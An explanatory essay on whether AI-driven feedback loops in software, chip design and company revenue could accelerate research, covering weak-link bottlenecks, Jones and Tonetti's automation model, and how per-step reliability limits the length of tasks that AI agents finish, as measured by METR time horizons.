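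The baseline also has no bottlenecks. When σ is 1, cheap AI labour in some tasks can make up without limit for scarce human labour in others. This helps explain why such low automation shares are enough, and it is also a reason for some doubt about those shares. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The equations also assume that any number of AI researchers can work usefully at once. The usual growth models make the same assumption, which Trammell considers implausible.

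The six-year figure is therefore better evidence about how strongly the loops reinforce each other than about timing. The condition is more informative because it shows that a sceptic would have to dispute the returns in each sector, the automation shares, or the assumption that tasks multiply.

### The economic loop inside one company

The economic loop can also run through the revenue of a single AI company, long before AI changes national output. One company can usually buy more chips without pushing up their price much, so its loop may be stronger than the economy-wide loop.

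Cunningham and colleagues use the network model's mathematics to add two revenue-funded loops to the core loop between algorithms and capabilities. Acceleration sustains itself only if three contributions sum to more than 1. The first comes from the core loop. The second comes from revenue spent on training compute and data, which raises capabilities directly. The third comes from revenue spent on compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improves algorithms.

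In the earlier invented example, where growth faded, the core loop had elasticities of 0.8 (from algorithms to capabilities) and 0.5 (from capabilities to new improvements), and the direct loop had an elasticity of 0.4. The formula that Cunningham and colleagues use here combines the loops by dividing the product of the core loop's elasticities, 0.8 × 0.5, by 1 minus the direct loop's elasticity. This gives 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67.

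Now suppose that a 1% increase in capabilities also raises revenue by 0.3%, and that the company spends the extra revenue on compute and data in proportion.

| Contribution | Invented elasticities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Training compute and data | 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.2) | 0.18 |
| Compute for experiments and AI researchers | 0.8 × 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.2) ÷ 0.6 | 0.20 |
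| Total | | 1.05 |

In the second row, 0.4 and 0.2 are the effects of training compute and data on capabilities. In the third row, 0.3 and 0.2 are the effects of experimental compute and inference compute on the flow of new algorithms. The three contributions add up to more than 1, although none exceeds 1 on its own. If extra capabilities raised revenue by only 0.2%, the total would fall to about 0.92.

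The second contribution doesn't depend on better algorithms. If a company's revenue responded strongly enough to capabilities, and capabilities responded strongly enough to compute and data, buying more compute and data could sustain the acceleration on its own. The more capable models would also help make the algorithms more efficient.

Economic loops depend on five elasticities that the core loop doesn't: the effect of capabilities on output, the effects of training compute and data on capabilities, and the effects of experimental and inference compute on algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues left these loops out of their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger loops to be slower. So their finding that feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't account for what reinvested revenue might add.

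### How strong the chip-design loop could be

Forethought estimated the software and chip-design loops separately before the network model appeared. Forethought's chip-design loop includes research at chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC and equipment makers such as ASML, but not the factory work that would need robots.

For chips, Forethought started from an r of about 5, based on an earlier report by Davidson that counted all the inputs to hardware research. It then adjusted the figure in several steps:

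- AI can replace only the thinking, which Forethought assumed to be 60% of the inputs. This lowers r to about 3.
- Better chips also let developers train more capable models, in addition to running more copies. This might double r to about 6.
- The easiest improvements come first, so r falls over time, perhaps to about 4.
- Some experts expect current chip technology to approach fundamental limits, which calls for a further reduction of unspecified size.

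Forethought still expected r to be "comfortably above 1" after these steps. The first step has a direct counterpart in the network model. If AI did all the thinking in chip research but none of the other work, fH would be 0.6, and chip research would contribute 5 × 0.6, or 3, to the total.

To combine loops, Forethought adds their r values and checks whether the sum exceeds 1. This is the network condition when AI does all the research in those sectors and the number of chips stays fixed. Two loops with r values of 0.6 and 0.5 would each fade alone but accelerate together. Forethought's figures of 1.2 for software and about 4 for chips add up to about 5.2, far above 1. Even if r for software were only 0.4, growth would slow down only if r for chips were below 0.6.

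Forethought put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip design alone and 75% for both loops together. If the two loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would already be 82.5%. But the same facts could weaken both. If extra intelligence doesn't help research much, perhaps because experiments limit its speed, neither loop gains much from better AI. If extra compute doesn't make AI much more intelligent, the chip loop is weaker.

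Forethought's analysis and the network model agree, but they should count as roughly one piece of evidence because they are not independent. Forethought based its analysis on then-unpublished mathematics by Halperin and Houlden, two of the network model's four authors. It took its starting value for chips from a report by Davidson, a third author.

How long chip returns can stay high is also uncertain. Forethought estimated that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current way of making chips, and about a millionfold in total if engineers approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computation must use. Software could improve about a trillionfold, though this figure is very uncertain. In the earlier example of a weak loop between software and chips, a hundredfold improvement in chips would raise both growth rates by only about 17%, so the easier gains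 would run out before the acceleration became noticeable. A network with high automation shares could speed up much more over the same range.

### What AI contributes to chip design now

AI already helps design the chips it runs on. AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that learns by trial and reward, has produced layouts for three generations of Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units. DeepMind calls these layouts "superhuman", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. The software company Synopsys says its customers have sent more than a hundred designs to the factory with the help of its AI tool, and it claims productivity gains of more than threefold.

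These systems mostly search for better settings or arrangements within a design. Borivoje Nikolić and Sagar Karandikar of the University of California, Berkeley, instead tried to get AI to invent new logic. Their system, ArchAgent, wrote rules for a processor's cache, the small fast memory that holds the data a program is likely to need next. In two days it found a rule that let the processor complete 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier rule did, on records of Google's workloads. On an older set of tests that researchers had already studied heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. This is a small example of diminishing returns, although the two tests also differ in other ways. Karandikar told Tom's Hardware that the work still needed a lot of human guidance, with people supplying the ideas and the language model working out the details.

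In 2026, the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all offered agents that do longer stretches of the design work. The agents write and test the code that describes a circuit's logic, and older programs with fixed rules check each proposal before the agent continues. Language models suit this work because it is done in code and gives quick, reliable feedback. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* found that every claim of a speed-up came from the suppliers or their customers, often with different baselines and qualifications such as "up to".

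A large gain on one task can also have a small effect on a whole project. The chairman of Empyrean, a Chinese supplier, said its agent had cut a layout task from four weeks to one. If that task occurs once in an 18-month project and no other work can proceed during it, the agent shortens the project by less than 4%.

Some whole projects seem to be getting faster. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom finished designing Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, in about nine months, and that AI is bringing design times below a year. It is hard to tell from the schedule alone how much time AI saved, because a chip with a narrower purpose can also be quicker to design.

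None of these figures measures the share of chip research that is automated, which the network model takes as an input. The weight of 5 reflects decades of progress from many kinds of research, including smaller transistors, new materials and better manufacturing equipment. An agent that did all circuit layout would still leave most of this research to people. Automating a few percent of the whole field would matter in the model, but the published examples come mainly from design, where tests are fast and software can check the result.

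Forethought expected AI to take over chip research later than software research because chip experts often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, and many of their experiments have to take place in the physical world. AI developers can record their own engineers at work, but they don't employ most of the people who know how to improve chips. Huxiu likewise sees data as a main obstacle, because most real chip designs stay inside the companies that made them. The chip sector, which has the largest weight in the model, may therefore be one of the harder ones to automate.

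## How one slow input limits the output of all

The baseline network model has no bottlenecks because it sets σ at 1. If σ is below 1, faster work on some tasks mostly leaves people waiting for the rest. Computer designers have worked with a simple version of this problem since the 1960s.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer, argued that the part of a program that engineers can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If a fraction p of the running time goes k times faster, then:

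overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent writing and debugging code and 10 spent choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, a saving of 81. Another tenfold gain in coding saves only about 8 more days, bringing the total to 10.9. Even instant coding would leave the 10 days spent choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

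Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps. In practice, a team that needs almost no time to code might run many more experiments and spend less time choosing among them. The law covers the case where this substitution is impossible (σ = 0).

### The weak-link formula

Economists call tasks "weak links" when σ between them is below 1, because the scarcest task then limits total output, as the weakest link limits a chain. The usual equation relates total output (Y) to the output of each task (Y₁, Y₂ and so on):

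Y^(−(1−σ)/σ) = α₁ × Y₁^(−(1−σ)/σ) + α₂ × Y₂^(−(1−σ)/σ) + …

Each α (alpha) measures how important a task is. When σ is 0.5, the exponents are all −1 and the equation becomes 1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …. Each task then adds a term to 1/Y, much as each step adds days to a project. If one task becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero, but the others stay.

In a competitive market, a task's share of this sum equals its share of total costs, s. Making the task unlimited therefore leaves 1 − s of the sum, and solving for Y shows that output rises by a factor of:

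(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. The paper also considers unlimited cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. It assumes that such work accounts for half of the two-thirds of GDP paid to workers.

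| σ | Gain in GDP from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain in GDP from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The 2% covers only the tasks that software performs today. If AI software takes over work that people now do, s must include that work too. The formula also describes a single jump in output and leaves out any new technology that better software might help discover.

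Losses can be much larger than gains. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from Jones and Tonetti's paper. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68%. The size of the loss depends heavily on σ. The equation gives 68% when σ is 0.2, 39% when it is 0.3 and 8% when it is 0.5. In the longer run, people could limit the loss by moving staff and machines to the failed tasks.

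### Moving people to the tasks that remain

Many programmers whose work has become free would do something else, but the weak-link formula keeps everyone on their original tasks, so it counts these programmers as contributing nothing. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the US think tank EIG, cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. For example, a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents can spend more time on a client's strategy.

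Suppose researchers divide their time equally among many tasks, and unlimited AI labour takes over a fraction f of them. If the researchers then spread themselves over the rest, each remaining task gets 1/(1−f) times as much human work. Multiplying this by the gain from the weak-link formula, with f in place of s, gives the ceiling on research output:

(1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table shows the ceilings when AI does 90% of the tasks, as multiples of the original output.

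| σ | Ceiling if researchers stay at their old tasks | Ceiling if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 370 |

The ceiling is 10, as in the 100-day project, because Amdahl's law assumes that whoever finishes the coding early goes straight on to the next step. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.61 nearly quadruples the ceiling, and nobody has measured σ for AI research precisely enough to tell the two values apart. We can therefore infer little about how much faster research could become from a statement such as "AI does 90% of the research".

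Moving people into the work AI can't do also raises the economy-wide figures. If half of all workers lost their cognitive jobs to AI and did the remaining human work as well as the people already doing it, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. This assumption is optimistic, since a good programmer may not be a good electrician, or even good at deciding which experiments to run. Moving people does little if the scarce input is something other than labor, such as computing power.

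### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti used the same kind of equation to study the US economy since 1950. In their model, either people or machines perform each task, and firms automate a task once machines become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterward because machines improve faster than people do.

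They measure total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after accounting for additional machines and workers. It grows according to:

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of workers)

The baseline includes workers getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, which accounts for essentially all the growth.

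Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that they made up little of total costs, and the tasks people still did, which improved slowly, would have limited overall growth.

This calculation sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Gechert and colleagues (2022) combined earlier estimates of the elasticity between machines and workers and argued for a mean of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) found values of 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper bounds on σ because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They note that computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%, although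 a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, the share should have grown as computing became cheaper.

The record of past automation is weaker evidence, because it comes from a language model. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years. It estimated that private businesses had automated 33% of tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023, which means machines took over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum lead of machines over workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the evidence for automation's large role disappears.

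Jones and Tonetti also assumed that firms tend to automate tasks where labour costs are higher than average. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, tend to be hard for machines.

### What the same model implies for the future

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output, and the higher output pays for more research. In one version, machines keep improving at the historical rate for private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

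| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year in 2075 | Nearly 10% a year in 2040 |
| Outcome if machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes in the distant future | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
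| Outcome if some tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year |

In the slower version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above what it would be if growth stayed constant. For the next 75 years, growth would look almost the same whether the economy was heading for an explosion or for stagnation.

If people must always do 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or caring for someone with dementia, then unlimited output on the other 95% produces a large but one-time increase in total output. After that, growth depends on how quickly people improve at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume a rate of 0.5% a year, a figure they say they chose by introspection.

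The loop's total strength is roughly:

(improvement of workers + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ initial growth of output

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For private business, the strength is (0.5% + 1.7% ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3%, or about 1. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, it is about 2. Growth explodes when the strength is above 1 and machines can eventually take over nearly every task. The full model puts private business at 0.95, just below the threshold, so automating 2% of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7% would probably be enough to cross it. Even with a strength of 2, the explosion is about 40 years away, because machines have to take over most of the weak links first.

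These numbers come from the March 2026 version, which carries a warning that they may change, and similar figures have changed before. In January, Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at 5 points or more, on a slightly different definition, while in March the smallest lead in any industry was about 3. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes only around half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti released another version in November 2026. The 68% loss that Neely cites that month suggests they may also have lowered σ from 0.3 to 0.2, which would make weak links limit output more.

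Jones expects a larger change in the long run than the slow simulation might suggest. In the journal version of his essay, published in Chinese as Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, he writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. According to an author's note, he was to become a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after finishing the essay.

### Why automation could go faster

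Critics of the paper mostly accept that weak links exist but disagree about how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere". The blogger expects annual growth of at least 30% by then, because automation would come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

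*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) identifies parts of the model that could make its predicted progress too slow. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas real companies have strong reasons to work on whichever task is holding them back, since solving it pays best. The single stock also means that ideas about AI can't speed up AI research in particular, so the model leaves out the software loop.

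Coey also suggests treating AI as digital labour, a third input besides machines and people. A company could increase it by investing, while the number of people grows slowly. In the model, a machine either replaces a person at a task or gives no help with it. In practice, AI may help a scientist choose better experiments, which would improve the weak links without automating them.

These are good reasons to doubt the dates, but they don't yet give a better forecast. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building models that include them. Strong incentives to automate a task don't make automation possible, and the tasks that remain may be the ones companies have already tried and failed to automate.

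The main disagreement is about the rate of automation. In the computer industry, machines took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate that halves the number of those tasks in about 17 years. If AI halved it every two years, weak links would limit output for a much shorter time.

### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculated how fast automation must proceed for AI labour to stay equally useful in research. As AI labour grows, each additional unit adds less, because the tasks still done by humans limit total output. Automating more tasks offsets this by giving AI more to do and letting people concentrate on fewer tasks. The two effects balance if the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks, (1−f)/f, shrinks at (1−σ) times the growth rate of AI labour per human, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

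For example, suppose σ is 0.5, AI does half the research tasks, and AI labour starts equal to human labour and doubles every year. The ratio of non-automated to automated tasks starts at 1 and has to fall by a factor of √2 each year. The automated share of tasks must therefore rise from 50% to about 59% after one year and 67% after two.

| Year | AI labour per human | Research output if AI stays at 50% of tasks | Automation share needed to keep pace | Research output if automation keeps pace |
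|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 59% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 67% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.9 | 80% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.0 | 97% | 272 |

If automation stays at 50%, 1% more AI labour adds 0.5% to research at the start but only 0.2% after two years. If automation keeps pace, 1% more AI labour continues to add 0.5%.

The required speed of automation depends on σ. Automation would have to reach about 73% after two years if σ is 0.3, but only 57% if σ is 0.8. If σ is 1, as in the baseline network model, the condition requires no further automation.

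Once AI does nearly everything, the required pace is easier to state as the share of the remaining human tasks that AI has to take over each year. If AI labour doubles every year, that share is about 29% at σ = 0.5, or 38% at σ = 0.3. The historical rates are 1.7% for private business and about 4% for the computer industry. AI research could be much easier to automate than the work of whole industries, because most of it takes place on computers, but AI companies would still need to automate many times faster than any industry in Jones and Tonetti's data.

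Automation that keeps pace stops the contribution of AI labour from falling, but progress accelerates only if the feedback from research to more AI labour is also strong enough. Progress continues even if automation falls behind, and research output in the table still rises by 60% in two years with no new automation. If AI labour grew more slowly, bottlenecks would also tighten more slowly, and a lower automation rate would be enough to keep pace.

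The condition treats all research tasks as equally important and equally suited to AI. It would be harder to meet if the last tasks were unusually difficult, perhaps because they require judgement about which problems are worth solving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a lack of research "taste" as one reason people could remain the bottleneck even when companies can run far more AI agents.

### Growth spurts

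A loop can speed up for a while even if it has a bottleneck that will eventually stop it. Suppose the efficiency of AI training (A) depends on two components. A₂ is something that AI can improve quickly, such as the speed of code, and A₁ is something it can't yet improve, such as the choice of what the model should learn. They combine like two steps in a project, with σ = 0.5:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

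If both components start at 2, A is 1. Even an unlimited improvement in A₂, which removes its term, only doubles A to 2.

The outcome differs if A₂ is the main constraint at first. In the next example, A₁ stays at 10 while A₂ starts at 1 and improves at a rate that doubles every year.

| Year | A₂ | Growth of A₂ | A | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 0.9 | |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.3 | 43% |
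| 2 | 3 | 100% | 2.3 | 77% |
| 3 | 9 | 200% | 4.7 | 105% |
| 4 | 45 | 400% | 8.2 | 73% |
| 5 | 405 | 800% | 9.8 | 19% |

For three years, total efficiency grows faster and faster, as it would at the start of an explosion. Then A₁ becomes the bottleneck and growth collapses, although A₂ is improving faster than ever. If A₁ had been improving by 10% a year, total growth would eventually have settled near that rate instead of stopping.

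Cunningham and colleagues think loops will probably weaken in this way, but add that even a temporary acceleration would be notable. In the example, efficiency rises almost elevenfold in five years.

Growth could also accelerate again if AI learned to improve A₁ just as A₂ stopped mattering, though only until some other component held it back. A series of these spurts could look like one long acceleration, but only if AI kept learning to do the next hard task in time.

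### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even without a bottleneck inside the software loop, faster AI research may not speed up much else. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms can accelerate on their own if greater algorithmic efficiency improves them a lot but improves broad capabilities only a little.

For example, suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI's skill at improving algorithms by 0.8% but its skill at other work by only 0.1%. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would make AI about 250 times better at improving algorithms but only twice as good at everything else. These numbers are hypothetical, and skills have no natural unit, but the example shows how a laboratory could measure explosive progress internally while its customers noticed modest improvements.

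Progress could also be too narrow to sustain the software loop. AI might become very good at improvements that a computer can score automatically, such as making code run faster, but remain poor at finding new training methods. The harder kinds of algorithmic research would then be the bottleneck, as A₁ was in the growth spurt.

It is an open question how separate these capabilities are. AI research includes programming, planning, writing and judging evidence, which are useful in other jobs, so better AI researchers should also be better at some other work. They may not be better at work that depends on physical skill, local knowledge or other people's trust. Cunningham and colleagues note that the reviews by Trammell and Korinek and by Jones largely set this distinction aside.

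A narrow acceleration would also strengthen the economic loop less. Customers pay for AI that is useful in their own work, so if AI got better only at improving algorithms, revenue would rise slowly and a company would have less money for chips and data.

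## From model architecture and training to agents that finish long tasks

An agent has to get many steps right in a row, so one unreliable kind of step can make the whole task fail. Better architectures and training make individual steps more reliable. This can let agents finish longer tasks, but how much longer depends on how errors add up over a run and the cost of continuing it.

### How reliability becomes task length

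Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is p^n, so half of all runs complete at least ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps.

| Success per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps that half of runs survive | Steps that 80% of runs survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 223 |
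| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it removes nine errors out of ten and makes runs ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests made up of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. The same relationship means that developers have to keep halving the error rate for task length to keep doubling.

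Repairing an error helps an agent as much as avoiding it. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine of every ten errors is as likely to finish a long task as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and attributed its growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

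### How accuracy changes during a run

The formula assumes that p stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning.

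Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that failure rate would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones with a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

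Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out intermediate reasoning before each answer ("thinking"). In another test, thinking models had to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. Assuming a constant error rate, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. A model can in theory add parts of the sum in parallel, so the test is a weaker guide to work in which each step depends on the last.

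*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up by testing the smaller Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a 400-step bookkeeping task. The model had to number each record, add two integers and flag any code that had appeared before. It never miscounted in 20 runs, but its rate of first errors in flagging repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, partly because some later codes repeated ones from much further back.

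When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval made one of the model's counts 10 too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval supplied the correct count before each later message, the model returned to it within two steps. These results come from one small model, and thinking might have prevented some of the errors, but they show that a single wrong value can persist until something outside the model corrects it.

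### Time horizons and the half-life model

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR measures time horizons in human working time. Its current set has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, or uses an estimate if it has no such times, and runs each AI agent several times on every task. It then fits a curve:

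chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/b).

A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent can finish in much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

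In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon.

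METR's measurements give several pairs to compare with this prediction. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports the pair for Opus 4.5. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from METR's 2026 analysis of the method.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
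| Half-life model | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | Just over 1 hour | About 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, if it had passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours | Over 2 hours | Over 0.22 |

The older model fits the half-life prediction fairly well, but the newer ones are far below it. The last row suggests that part of the gap comes from the curve METR fits. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. The Opus 4.5 figures also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a fitting mistake that had generally made 80% horizons too low.

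### Falling failure rates or different tasks

Gus Hamilton offered another explanation in January 2026, that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. He fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to Ord's half-life model. When the parameter is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when it is below 1, the rate falls over time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The values for models imply an 80% horizon that is 0.15 to 0.28 times the 50% horizon. Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis as evidence against his model.

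But the same pattern can appear even when the failure rate doesn't fall during any task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a 10% chance of failure per hour, and the other half are hard, with a 90% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36% of three-hour tasks. Its failure rate seems to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second and 11% in the third, because most runs on hard tasks fail in the first hour and the remaining runs are mostly on easy tasks.

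Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for agents. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

Zhao proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any METR curve on which the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Such a curve therefore can't show that agents become more reliable during a task. Running each task twice provides more information. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the chance that an agent succeeds in both runs of a one-hour task should equal its chance of completing a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour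 than in the first, so the single task with the same chance of success would be longer than two hours.

Zhao looked for this pattern in METR's records of individual runs and found no model that clearly showed it. For five leading models in the older data, the results pointed in the opposite direction. In the newer data, that result disappears if the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. Where it holds, it could mean either that errors compound during a task or that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need. Zhao's method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which these data can't confirm. The constant-rate model is therefore still a useful approximation within a task, but it predicts success across different tasks poorly.

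The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily beyond that. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

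### Limits of the measure at long tasks

METR has few tasks long enough to measure the strongest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those. It used estimates for the rest, and its analysis suggests that about a fifth of estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. A few tasks can also change the result. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it removes five machine-learning tasks on which the model scored highly.

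METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a follow-up study, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A 16-hour horizon on these tasks would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can do two days of an employee's ordinary work.

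### Context and memory

An agent relies on its context, the text its model can process at once. The context includes the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and the results of tools it used. In standard models, a mechanism called attention compares each new token (a word or part of one) with every earlier token. Doubling the length of the context therefore requires about four times as many comparisons over a whole run.

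To avoid repeating earlier calculations, the model keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each layer. This key-value cache can take more memory than the model itself. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has 64 layers, each with 8 pairs of keys and values, and every key or value contains 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token needs:

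2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes

The cache for a context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 26 GB. The parameters take about 66 GB, but agents running on the same chips can share them. Agents working on separate tasks need their own caches, so ten agents with contexts of this length would need about 262 GB for their caches. Longer contexts let each agent consult more of its earlier work, but fewer agents then fit on the same chips. Serval's experiment with irrelevant text shows that more text can also make an agent less reliable.

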